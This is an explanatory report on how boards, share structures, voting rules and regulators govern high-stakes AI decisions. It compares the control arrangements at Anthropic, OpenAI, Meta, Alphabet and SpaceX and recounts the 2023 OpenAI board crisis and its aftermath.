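# Improving decision-making structures in AI companies and governments: boards, voting rules and deliberation

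## Which decisions matter and what makes a decision good

Institutional decision-making is how an organisation, such as a company, ministry or regulator, chooses what to do. In artificial intelligence, a fairly small number of people make the decisions that carry the largest risks. They are the directors and executives of the companies that build the most capable systems, and the ministers and officials with power over those companies. They work within rules that set who has the last word, who may dismiss whom, what evidence the group sees, how many votes a proposal needs and how long members have to discuss it. Research on improving these rules draws on company law, psychology, risk management and the history of older hazardous industries.

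### The decisions at issue

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, use "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that builds one faces seven decisions with high stakes:

- Whether to train it. A training run, in which a model learns from data on thousands of chips, can take months. The finished model can pose risks before any customer touches it, because employees may use it and thieves may steal it.
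- How to test it: which dangerous abilities to look for, who looks, and how much time they get.
- Whether to release it, to whom and in what form. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded.
- Whether to pause training, testing or use when something looks wrong.
- When to restart after a pause, and on what evidence.
- Whether to disclose an incident, to whom and how soon.
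- Whether to remove the chief executive, who takes or shapes most of the other six decisions.

A government decides whether to permit an activity, whether to restrict what a company may build or sell, whether to inspect the company's systems and records, and how to respond to an emergency when waiting for the ordinary procedure would do too much harm.

Ziosi and colleagues place the decision to deploy a model in the fourth of five standard stages: planning, identifying risks, analysing them, evaluating them and reducing them. Planning comes first because it settles how much risk is acceptable. If directors wait to decide this until the test results are in and the launch date is set, they can choose a limit that the model already meets.

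### Who answers to whom

In an ordinary company, authority runs down from the shareholders, who elect the board of directors with one vote per share. The board legally directs the company, appoints and removes its chief executive, and oversees its risks. The chief executive runs the business day to day and directs the staff. Information has to travel up the same chain. Engineers are usually the first to learn that a model did something alarming, and the board finds out only if managers pass it on.

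The chart can mislead about who holds power, since a founder with most of the votes picks the directors who are supposed to supervise the founder. Chief executives often sit on the board, and some chair it, which gives them more influence than their single vote suggests. A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its board. AI companies have altered the standard chain of authority in several ways. OpenAI, for example, originally put its commercial arm under a nonprofit's board.

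A fiduciary duty is a director's legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the interests of the company and those it serves. Care means, roughly, that directors inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they do not use their position for private gain. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Delaware, the American state with the most influential company law, has allowed this form since 2013. Directors decide how much weight to give each of these interests, so the form permits caution but does not guarantee it.

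A safety framework is a company's published set of rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it unless a law or contract prevents it. How firmly the framework binds the company therefore depends a good deal on who must approve changes. Independent directors, who have no job at the company and no tie to it that would bias their judgement, matter most when the board judges the chief executive's own proposals.

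In government, voters elect a legislature, which passes statutes giving particular powers to a minister or to an agency, a public body with its own staff and often some protection from daily political instruction. Officials may use only the powers the statute gives them, and courts can overturn actions that go beyond those powers. The details of the statute matter a great deal, since an agency that may inspect but not forbid can discover a danger and then have to ask somebody else to act.

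### Why a good decision can end badly

If a board releases a model and nothing goes wrong, the directors may have judged well, or they may have taken a reckless chance and been lucky. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether people can tell good judgement from luck. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would raise the man's life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it.

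On the simplest reading of those numbers, the choice to operate looks sound. The man can expect 10 more years without the operation, while a 92 per cent chance of about 15 years with it averages 13.8, and success would also end his pain. The outcome of the operation doesn't change this calculation. Yet the students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success added 0.70 points to the rating.

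Twenty students is a very small sample, and each of them saw both versions of every story, so some remembered and repeated their earlier rating. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online and showed each person only one version. The gap grew, with the same decision on the same odds rated 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. Most participants said they should, and in every group the average rating for how much to consider the outcome was above 4 out of 5. These were members of the public reading a paragraph about surgery, so the size of the effect may not carry over to regulators or investors judging a company, though they are probably not immune.

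Baron and Hershey note that outcomes are still evidence of a decision's quality in some circumstances. If an outsider does not know what the decision-maker knew, a disaster is a reasonable first sign of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the results of many similar decisions, but a board approving an unprecedented model has no such record. Outsiders seldom know what the directors knew, which is a strong reason for directors to record their evidence and reasoning before the outcome is known. American courts already judge directors mainly by their process. Under the business judgment rule, they generally do not second-guess directors who informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no conflict of interest, even when the decision lost money.

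### What can be judged beforehand

In 2021, Moss, Clayton and Green set out to organise the study of institutional decisions. They list six parts of a good decision, drawn from the work of professional decision analysts. The group making the decision is clear about what it is deciding, knows its goals, generates options, gathers evidence, reasons soundly from it and commits to act. Anyone can check most of this on the day of the vote. For decisions about AI, five checks are especially useful.

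A good decision depends first on understanding the information behind it. If a safety team reports that a model gave no harmful answer to 520 test prompts, how much that should reassure a director depends on what rate of harmful answers counts as dangerous. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses: that the model is dangerous, and that it does harm half as often and is acceptable. If "dangerous" means one harmful answer in 100, the result is strong evidence that the model is acceptable, and a director who began at even odds should now put the chance that it is dangerous at about 7 per cent. If it means one in 1,000, the same result is weak evidence, and the chance falls only to about 44 per cent. The calculation assumes that the prompts are roughly independent and that the model does not behave differently when it detects a test, and both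 assumptions are generous. A director who hears that there were no failures, but not how rare a failure the test could have caught, has learned little. Existing tests are far too small to give much reassurance about catastrophic harms, which may be very rare.

A good decision also depends on which options the board considers. A board offered only "release or don't" will tend to miss the choices in between, such as releasing to a limited group, releasing without the riskiest functions, or testing for another month. In that case, whoever drafted the agenda has already made part of the decision by leaving those choices out.

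The list of six omits incentives, which can undermine every item on it. *Improving decision making in key institutions*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that owners ultimately expect a for-profit company to maximise their returns, even where this harms other people. A director or executive whose wealth depends on a launch may reason sincerely and still find the reassuring evidence more persuasive. Outsiders can find out before a vote who stands to gain.

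A decision can be made too slowly or too quickly. A committee that needs three weeks to meet cannot deal with a model that is misbehaving today. But if a board has only one evening to read a long safety report, it will probably approve whatever management recommends. The right pace depends on how fast the harm could grow and whether the company can reverse the decision.

Finally, someone has to be able to carry out the decision. An order to pause training has little effect if the staff who control the computers do not recognise the authority of the person who gave it, or if nobody has worked out how to stop the run safely. Moss and colleagues count commitment to action as part of the decision itself, which seems right for a pause.

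### Two ways to be wrong

A body that can say yes or no can make two kinds of error. It can allow something it should have stopped (unsafe approval) or stop something it should have allowed (needless refusal).

Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed to pregnant women from the late 1950s, is the standard example of unsafe approval. It caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kaur notes that in early drug approvals, the absence of observed harm in small trials was taken as evidence of safety. Inferring too much from 520 clean prompts is the same mistake. Medicine responded by requiring trials large enough to support the claims companies based on them.

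For someone who needs a COVID-19 test now, a delayed decision can have the same effect as a needless refusal. According to an 80,000 Hours profile, people in the United States waited much longer for reliable rapid tests than people in similar countries did, which arguably slowed the country's response. The profile does not identify the bottleneck, so the case does not prove that an official wrongly rejected a particular test.

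An unsafe approval produces victims whom journalists can find and name, but nobody can identify the people whom a needlessly refused product would have helped. Because people judge decisions so strongly by their outcomes, an official has reason to lean towards refusal. A company executive has reason to lean towards release, since delay reduces revenue immediately, while the harm from a release may never come or may fall on others.

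*Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an AI developer that could cause a catastrophe by moving too fast, but that could also move too slowly and leave a less cautious rival to cause one. Holden Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the funder Open Philanthropy, and later joined the AI company Anthropic. In a later interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (80,000 Hours), he argued that many developers do not want to slow down, and that little would change if the safety-minded ones withdrew. If he is right, one company's refusal to release a system adds less safety than it appears to. But this belief is convenient for anyone who works at a company competing to build AI, so a board should want evidence for it each time somebody offers it as a reason to release. The argument is weaker for a government, whose refusal can bind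 every company in its territory, though not those abroad. The number of votes needed for approval should depend partly on how the harm from moving too fast compares with the harm from moving too slowly.

### The movement to improve institutional decisions, and a doubt about it

People have studied organisational decisions for decades under names such as decision analysis, operations research and organisational behaviour. "Improving institutional decision-making" became a distinct cause within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time. In 2017, 80,000 Hours published a profile by Jess Whittlestone that ranked it among the most pressing problems to work on. Ian David Moss started an online group in 2018, and it had nearly 900 members by the time Moss and colleagues set out their plans for 2021. They considered it unsettled which institutions matter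 most and which interventions work, and proposed to find out. The Effective Institutions Project, founded in 2021, has treated AI governance as a core concern from the start. It now devotes most of its resources to that work, according to a message from the project published by Founders Pledge, a group that advises donors.

The argument for working on institutional decision-making is that better decisions in a few powerful bodies would help with almost every other problem. 80,000 Hours still recommends this work, but with less confidence than it has in other areas. The experts it consulted disagree about what to focus on, and institutions often decline to adopt methods that require effort now and promise only abstract benefits later. A better procedure also makes an institution more effective at pursuing whatever aims it already has, which benefits everyone else only if those aims are good.

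A reader of Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* suggested that new institutions, such as prediction markets and improved voting systems, might help society handle AI. Karnofsky replied that he thought the goal was good but had two reasons for working on something else. Advanced AI might arrive before such reforms matured. He also found it very hard to identify changes that would improve all decision-making, because the long-run effects of a reform such as a new voting system are hard to predict as the context changes. He preferred to work out which specific measures would most reduce the largest risks, and then ask which institutional changes would help people evaluate and act on those measures.

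This is a good objection to the search for a universal reform, and the history of the field gives no strong reason to dismiss it. It is much weaker against proposals for a particular board that must decide whether to release a particular kind of model, because the people, their powers and the likely errors are known in some detail. Time is also less of a problem, since a board can change many of its own procedures at a single meeting.

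## Deciding who has final control of an AI company

Control of the board is much harder to change than procedure because it depends on the company's charter (its founding legal document) and on who holds which shares. Directors who stop a profitable release may lose their seats if the people who elect them disagree. Judging a company's structure therefore requires knowing who can appoint and remove directors, who can amend the charter, and what the directors may lawfully put above profit.

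Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet are all Delaware companies. Amending a Delaware company's charter normally requires a board proposal and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. If the amendment would damage the special rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class also vote on it separately. A company can depart from one vote per share by creating classes with different voting and economic rights. Founders commonly use these classes to sell most of a company and keep control of it. Share classes can also give control to a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose and that has the power to put the company's stated mission above profit.

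### Founders with most of the votes

Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX leave final control with their founders. Meta's ordinary shares carry one vote each. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, owns nearly all of a second class of shares, which carry ten votes each. If a fraction *b* of all shares carry ten votes each, their holders cast 10*b* / (1 + 9*b*) of the total, a majority once *b* passes one eleventh, or about 9 per cent. Zuckerberg owns a little under 14 per cent of Meta and, according to the company's 2025 filings, has about 61 per cent of the votes. He can elect or remove every director without anyone else's support, and defeat a proposal that all the other shareholders back.

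Meta spent years resisting activist shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns on that subject, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The outside shareholders had no way to replace Meta's directors, although different directors might have made the same choices.

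Alphabet, which owns the AI developer Google DeepMind, also has ten-vote shares, along with a class that carries no votes. Its co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together held about 52 per cent of the votes in 2025. Neither has a majority alone and neither is chief executive, so either founder would need the other's agreement or a good deal of outside support to force through a reckless decision.

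SpaceX, which Elon Musk runs, bought his AI company xAI in early 2026 and later sold shares to the public. Figures from before both events gave him roughly 79 per cent of SpaceX's votes and 42 per cent of its equity. The two transactions will have changed those numbers, but he probably still has control. The Straits Times describes the share sale as concentrating power with him. xAI started as a Nevada benefit corporation, which is similar to Delaware's public benefit corporation, but dropped that status in 2024, showing that a founder with enough votes can adopt a public purpose and later abandon it.

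Directors of an ordinary company also have less legal freedom to favour outsiders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the directors should have considered the harm that Meta's business did to shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that particular company. Directors at Meta or Alphabet can still refuse to release a dangerous model, because lawsuits, bans and lost customers would hurt the company. But they have to be able to justify the refusal as good for the company over time, which is harder when the people at risk have no dealings with the company and the harm would be difficult to trace to it.

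Founder control can help safety because a founder can give up a year's revenue to fix a problem without fearing dismissal, which few hired executives can do. But everything then depends on the judgement of one or two people, which may get worse with age, rivalry or wealth, and nobody inside the company can correct it.

### A foundation that appoints the whole board

OpenAI's structure gives a charity control of the board. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a commercial arm in 2019. The nonprofit's board could dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he was back in the job within days. In October 2025, OpenAI turned the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received about 26 per cent of the new company, while Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

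State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court when a charity's assets are at risk of serving private owners. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, therefore had real bargaining power over the restructuring. They let it proceed on terms that included these:

- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. Microsoft and the other investors elect nobody.
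- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' returns.
- The committee that oversees safety and security stays with the Foundation, and its chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
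- OpenAI gives notice before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The mission-only rule is stricter than ordinary public benefit law. Suppose another month of testing would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could weigh that loss against the value of the test. OpenAI's directors may not do so when the question is one of safety or security. But someone has to decide which questions count as safety or security. The company can settle a safety question months before the board considers it as one, by promising investors a launch date or by budgeting too few chips for the testing team. The mission is also broad enough to justify either testing longer or releasing now, since a director can sincerely believe that humanity benefits from getting the model sooner.

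A more basic weakness is that the two boards overlap. At the restructuring, every Foundation director also sat on OpenAI Group's board except Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. If OpenAI Group's board approves a release that it should have stopped, the Foundation's board has the power to dismiss its members, but those same people hold nearly all the votes there. A second Foundation director who did not sit on the company's board could ask independent questions and record a dissent, but two people cannot outvote the rest. The Foundation's right to appoint the company's directors therefore gives strong protection against investors who want a more compliant board, but very little against the board's own mistakes.

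OpenAI could also try to renegotiate the agreement. A critic interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify it because its structure was getting in the way of selling shares at a reasonable price. This is speculation, and Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that OpenAI does not plan to go public before 2027, so the question may not come up soon. But the agreement is vulnerable because the officials who made it can also relax it, and voters or governors will eventually replace those officials.

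### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic combines a mission guardian with founder control. It is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. When it first explained this structure in 2023, Anthropic argued that its legal status was not enough, because it does not make directors answer to the public for how they weigh the public's interests. So it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees, which elects some of the directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the Trust as a purpose trust, meaning that it serves a stated aim and has no named beneficiaries. The Trust acts through a special class of Anthropic's shares.

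Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, chairs the Trust. Other trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a lawyer with a background in international affairs. According to Anthropic, no trustee has a financial stake in the company, and the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with it. The company therefore has a say in who oversees it, and no outside body can replace trustees who have grown too close to it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz worries that the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general, not for AI safety.

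The Trust acquired its board seats in stages. Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, giving Trust-appointed directors a majority, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston noted in an online discussion of the Trust's real influence.

That majority depends on one of the seven seats. The Trust elects three directors and the other shareholders elect three, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the AP expects the founders to control. In an earlier Reuters account, published in The Straits Times, the Trust elected four directors and the other shareholders three. Both descriptions give the Trust a nominal majority, but under the later one it would need the founders' agreement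 to replace the director who may cast the deciding vote.

The Trust's power over Anthropic's board allowed the company to put a founder on that committee, which limits the Trust's power. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. It used the exemption to appoint Daniela Amodei, who is a co-founder, the company's president, the chair of its board and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

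Suppose the trustees believe the chief executive is about to release a model that is too dangerous. They cannot order him to stop, and as NDTV Profit points out, the prospectus gives them no direct power to dismiss him. They have to work through directors. If their three directors are unwilling to act, the trustees can replace them, but that takes time. Three votes out of seven are still not enough, so the trustees also need the seventh director. If that person sides with the founders, the trustees cannot fill the seat with someone else without the founders' consent. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press more generally that trustees who disagree with management have to go to the trouble of removing directors, and may not be able to remove a majority.

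### The founders' share

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock. A single Class F share, held by Founder LLC, gives seven co-founders most of the votes on general matters.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, one vote per share | Yes |
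| N | Mainly business partners | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | General matters, with 50.1% of all votes | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion Class A shares sold at $83 each. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz put the company's value at roughly $1.5 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares at that price, so the offering covered only about 6 per cent of the company.

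When Meta issues new ordinary shares or Zuckerberg sells some of his ten-vote shares, his percentage of the votes falls. By contrast, the Class F share's weight adjusts to keep it at 50.1 per cent of the votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains from the final prospectus. If the Class A shares have *V* votes in total, the single Class F share has about 1.004 × *V*. The founders also own Class A shares, which vote on top of the 50.1 per cent. The seven holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* add up to 1.7 billion shares, or around 9 per cent of the company.

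Dario Amodei shares control of the Class F share with the six other founders. Each has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can decide how the share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Libnanews reports that some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share generally votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders did. This arrangement is safer than Musk's or Zuckerberg's in one respect, because a founder with a bad idea has to convince three colleagues. How much safer depends on how often the founders disagree, and they have worked together since before they left OpenAI in 2020.

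Founder control can end if enough founders leave Founder LLC, which a founder does by quitting Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being dismissed for cause. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that if fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels Classes F and E without payment. The Trust then keeps its seats and the Class A shareholders elect the rest. According to The Straits Times, founders' successors count as members, so the arrangement may outlast the founders.

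At that stage the company also moves to a staggered board. The directors split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so about a third of the seats come up for election each year. A buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares would have to win elections in successive years to take all the seats open to shareholders. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly given up staggered boards this century because annual elections make directors more responsive to shareholders. Making directors less responsive to shareholders is a reason for a mission guardian to want a staggered board, although it also protects directors who are merely complacent.

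### Who can overrule the Trust

A mission guardian's power is not secure if others can easily abolish the guardian. Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a supermajority of shareholders (a required share of votes above one half) could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The company called the Trust experimental and wanted a way out if it failed. The 2024 essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details and had never shown that the Trust could do anything the shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune still described the investors' power to terminate the arrangement as a key difference from OpenAI.

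The cover of the October registration statement says that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors, and that employees' Class E shares vote on "certain limited matters". It does not mention a supermajority of investors. After a close reading of the filing, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. If he is right, the trustees can still be overridden after the share sale, but by different people. It is unclear whether outside investors also keep their own way to override the trustees. If it required a supermajority of all votes on general matters, they could not use it without the founders, because everyone other than Founder LLC holds a combined 49.9 per cent of those votes.

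An override shared by founders and employees is better than one that investors hold. Employees know the technology, and some would probably leave if the founders tried to destroy the Trust for money. thezvi adds that employees' voting weight depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours those who have given up the most personal gain. The founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity.

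Yet these people still have the most to lose from a long pause. At $83 a share, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion, and the 20 per cent that a founder keeps comes to about $4 billion. A founder who plans to fund good causes with the other 80 per cent also has a reason to want a high share price. The trustees are the only people in the structure with no financial interest in whether the company pauses, so an override should be hard to use, and any use of it should be public. But trustees can be wrong too, and it would be alarming to put a self-selecting body of five in charge of a company this powerful if nobody could correct it. An override that required a long delay, published reasons and a very large majority would make it possible to deal with a failing Trust without making it easy to abolish the Trust during an argument about a release.

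### The five companies compared

| Company | Who appoints and removes directors | Who can change the charter | What directors may put above profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust elects three and nominates a fourth, subject to a committee's consent. The founders' 50.1% decides the other three | The board and the founders. On one reading, founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | The public benefit and the people affected, balanced against returns |
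| OpenAI | The Foundation appoints and removes all of them | The board, which the Foundation appoints, and shareholders. The attorneys general get notice of significant changes | On safety and security, directors consider only the mission. Elsewhere they balance, as at Anthropic |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes (2025) | The board and Zuckerberg | Nothing for its own sake. Caution has to serve the company |
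| Alphabet | Page and Brin, with about 52% jointly (2025) | The board, Page and Brin | As at Meta |
| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Musk, with about 79% before the 2026 share sale | The board and Musk | Broadly as at Meta |

All five designs keep ordinary investors from taking over the company. At Anthropic, someone who bought every Class A share on the market would still have less than half the votes on general matters and no say over the Trust's directors. At OpenAI, even an investor with a large stake can't elect any directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares Anthropic with the New York Times, where a family trust has long held special shares that elect most of the directors.

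A hostile offer made to the board is a separate danger because directors may have a legal duty to accept it. Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors, even if they distrusted Musk, would have breached their duties by rejecting a price so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation may consider what the buyer would do with the company, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's boards have a lawful reason to refuse. Meta and Alphabet rely instead on their founders' votes to block a takeover, but those votes give no protection if the founders want to sell.

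The designs differ most in how they check the people already in charge. Meta and SpaceX have no internal check on the founder, and Alphabet's only one is that its two founders might disagree. At OpenAI, nobody has founder's votes and the directors can remove Altman, but those directors review their own decisions when they sit as the Foundation. Anthropic has a body of outsiders with no money at stake and three secure board seats, which is a stronger check on its leaders than any of the other four companies has. Those seats let the outsiders voice their views and see the board's papers, but don't give them control of the company.

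The most useful further changes would be fairly small. Anthropic could give the Trust an unconditional fourth seat. OpenAI could fill most of the Foundation's board with people who have no seat at OpenAI Group. Either change would take some power from the current leaders, which is probably why neither company has made it. A board may also have to go to court to enforce its written powers, as the independent board of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's did against its owner, Unilever.

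### Enforcing a public benefit duty

Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on the public benefit corporation, but in Delaware, directors who neglect the public side of their duty usually face few consequences. The test is close to the business judgment rule. An informed and disinterested decision satisfies the duty to balance public and shareholder interests unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning the company's shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest. A board that read a worrying safety report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway would very likely pass.

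The law also lets only shareholders sue the directors for striking the wrong balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the company between them. For a listed company, the threshold is 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Employees and customers who own no shares cannot bring such a claim. Neither can other members of the public, because directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the company's purpose, although someone harmed by a model may still sue over the injury.

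The $2 million threshold made it much easier for Anthropic's shareholders to qualify to bring a claim. In May 2026, when investors valued the private company at $965 billion, shareholders needed a combined stake of about $19 billion. Since the listing, $2 million has been enough. At the offering price, that is just over 24,000 shares, which a small fund or a group of concerned individuals could assemble. They would still have to show that the directors had failed to meet a very forgiving standard, and hardly any judgments show how a court would apply that standard to a case about safety.

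There is also no agreed way to tell whether a company advanced humanity's long-term interests, whereas a court can see that profits fell. The law requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it promoted its public benefit, but lets the company choose the standards. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people inside Silicon Valley really believe their work is good for humanity, and might not think to ask how anyone should measure it. Gadinis is more hopeful. He thinks a public listing could matter as much as anything in Anthropic's charter, because a listed company has to disclose more and faces constant questions from investors.

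OpenAI's arrangement is easier to enforce than Anthropic's for two reasons. First, a rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions is more definite than a duty to balance the mission against other interests. If the minutes of a safety decision recorded a discussion of lost revenue, they would be evidence that the directors had broken the rule. Second, the attorneys general supervise the Foundation as a charity, so they can act without owning shares, though they would have to learn of the breach and be willing to act against one of the most valuable companies in their states. No comparable official supervises Anthropic's trustees, and a purpose trust has no beneficiaries who could sue them.

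Shareholders can also use the balancing duty to challenge caution. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. An investor who thinks the company has given up too much can bring the same kind of claim as one who thinks it has risked too much, under the same $2 million threshold. The forgiving standard then favours safety, because it protects a board that halts a release just as much as one that approves it.

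## Making sure a board can use its powers

A board's lawful decision can still fail if staff threaten to leave, the main supplier sides with the chief executive or the owner finds a way around it. This happened to two boards that had real powers on paper. In 2023, staff and Microsoft forced OpenAI's board to take Sam Altman back. The directors who guarded Ben & Jerry's social mission tried to end sales in a disputed territory, but the owner arranged for those sales to continue indefinitely.

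### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, six people sat on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, an AI researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive; and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. OpenAI had warned investors in writing that its mission came before profit and that they should think of their money almost as a donation.

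Sutskever took his concerns about Altman to the board in a 52-page memo. According to some accounts in a republished Verge report, much of the material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley signed the decision to remove Altman. They held four of the six votes, so the board would have deadlocked if one of them had sided with Altman and Brockman.

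*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) reconstructs what followed, largely from press reports. The directors told Altman of the decision by video call at noon on 17 November, without Brockman present. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, gave no examples and made Murati interim chief executive. Brockman resigned. Microsoft, which held 49 per cent of the commercial arm, had learned of the decision only minutes before the announcement. It publicly promised to keep working with OpenAI and privately pressed the board to reinstate Altman. Other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return.

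OpenAI's executives also challenged the board. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a reasonable legal point, because the nonprofit's board owed its duty to the mission and not to investors. But it was a terrible answer to give people whose jobs and savings depended on the company.

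On 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. The next day, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and Altman came back. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. On 22 November, the board gave in and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

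### What the review and the trial added

OpenAI's new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal, and the company published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had the authority to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. The firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had rushed, had given important partners no notice, had not let Altman answer their concerns and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. The lawyers were working for the people who had replaced the old directors, and OpenAI did not publish the evidence behind the summary, but their criticism of how the board carried out the dismissal fits the undisputed events.

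The former directors testified in spring 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in California. In video testimony reported by Fortune, Toner said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also accused him of manipulating the board's processes, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, and said she learned of ChatGPT's release when an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. McCauley, who had joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about its nonprofit structure, as Piedmont Exedra reported, testified that a series of smaller interactions made her doubt whether she could trust Altman. Under cross-examination, Altman said he believed he was completely trustworthy, though he had heard people call him a liar, according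 to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

All of this is testimony, and no court has decided whose account is right. It also conflicts less with WilmerHale's conclusion than it seems to. Courthouse News reported Toner's view that the original mission was closely tied to safety, and that safety became less of a priority as the commercial arm grew. A director who can't rely on what the chief executive tells her can't judge whether his products are safe, even if she knows of nothing wrong with them. Safety was probably one reason the directors cared so much about candour, although no particular danger seems to have prompted the vote.

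The jury decided only whether Musk had sued OpenAI in time, although the testimony covered much more. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity and enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reported that nine jurors agreed unanimously, after less than two hours, that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors therefore did not decide whether anyone had betrayed the charity or whether Microsoft had helped. Nobody asked them whether the board was right to dismiss Altman, and the judge repeatedly kept out evidence about AI safety. Musk said he would appeal.

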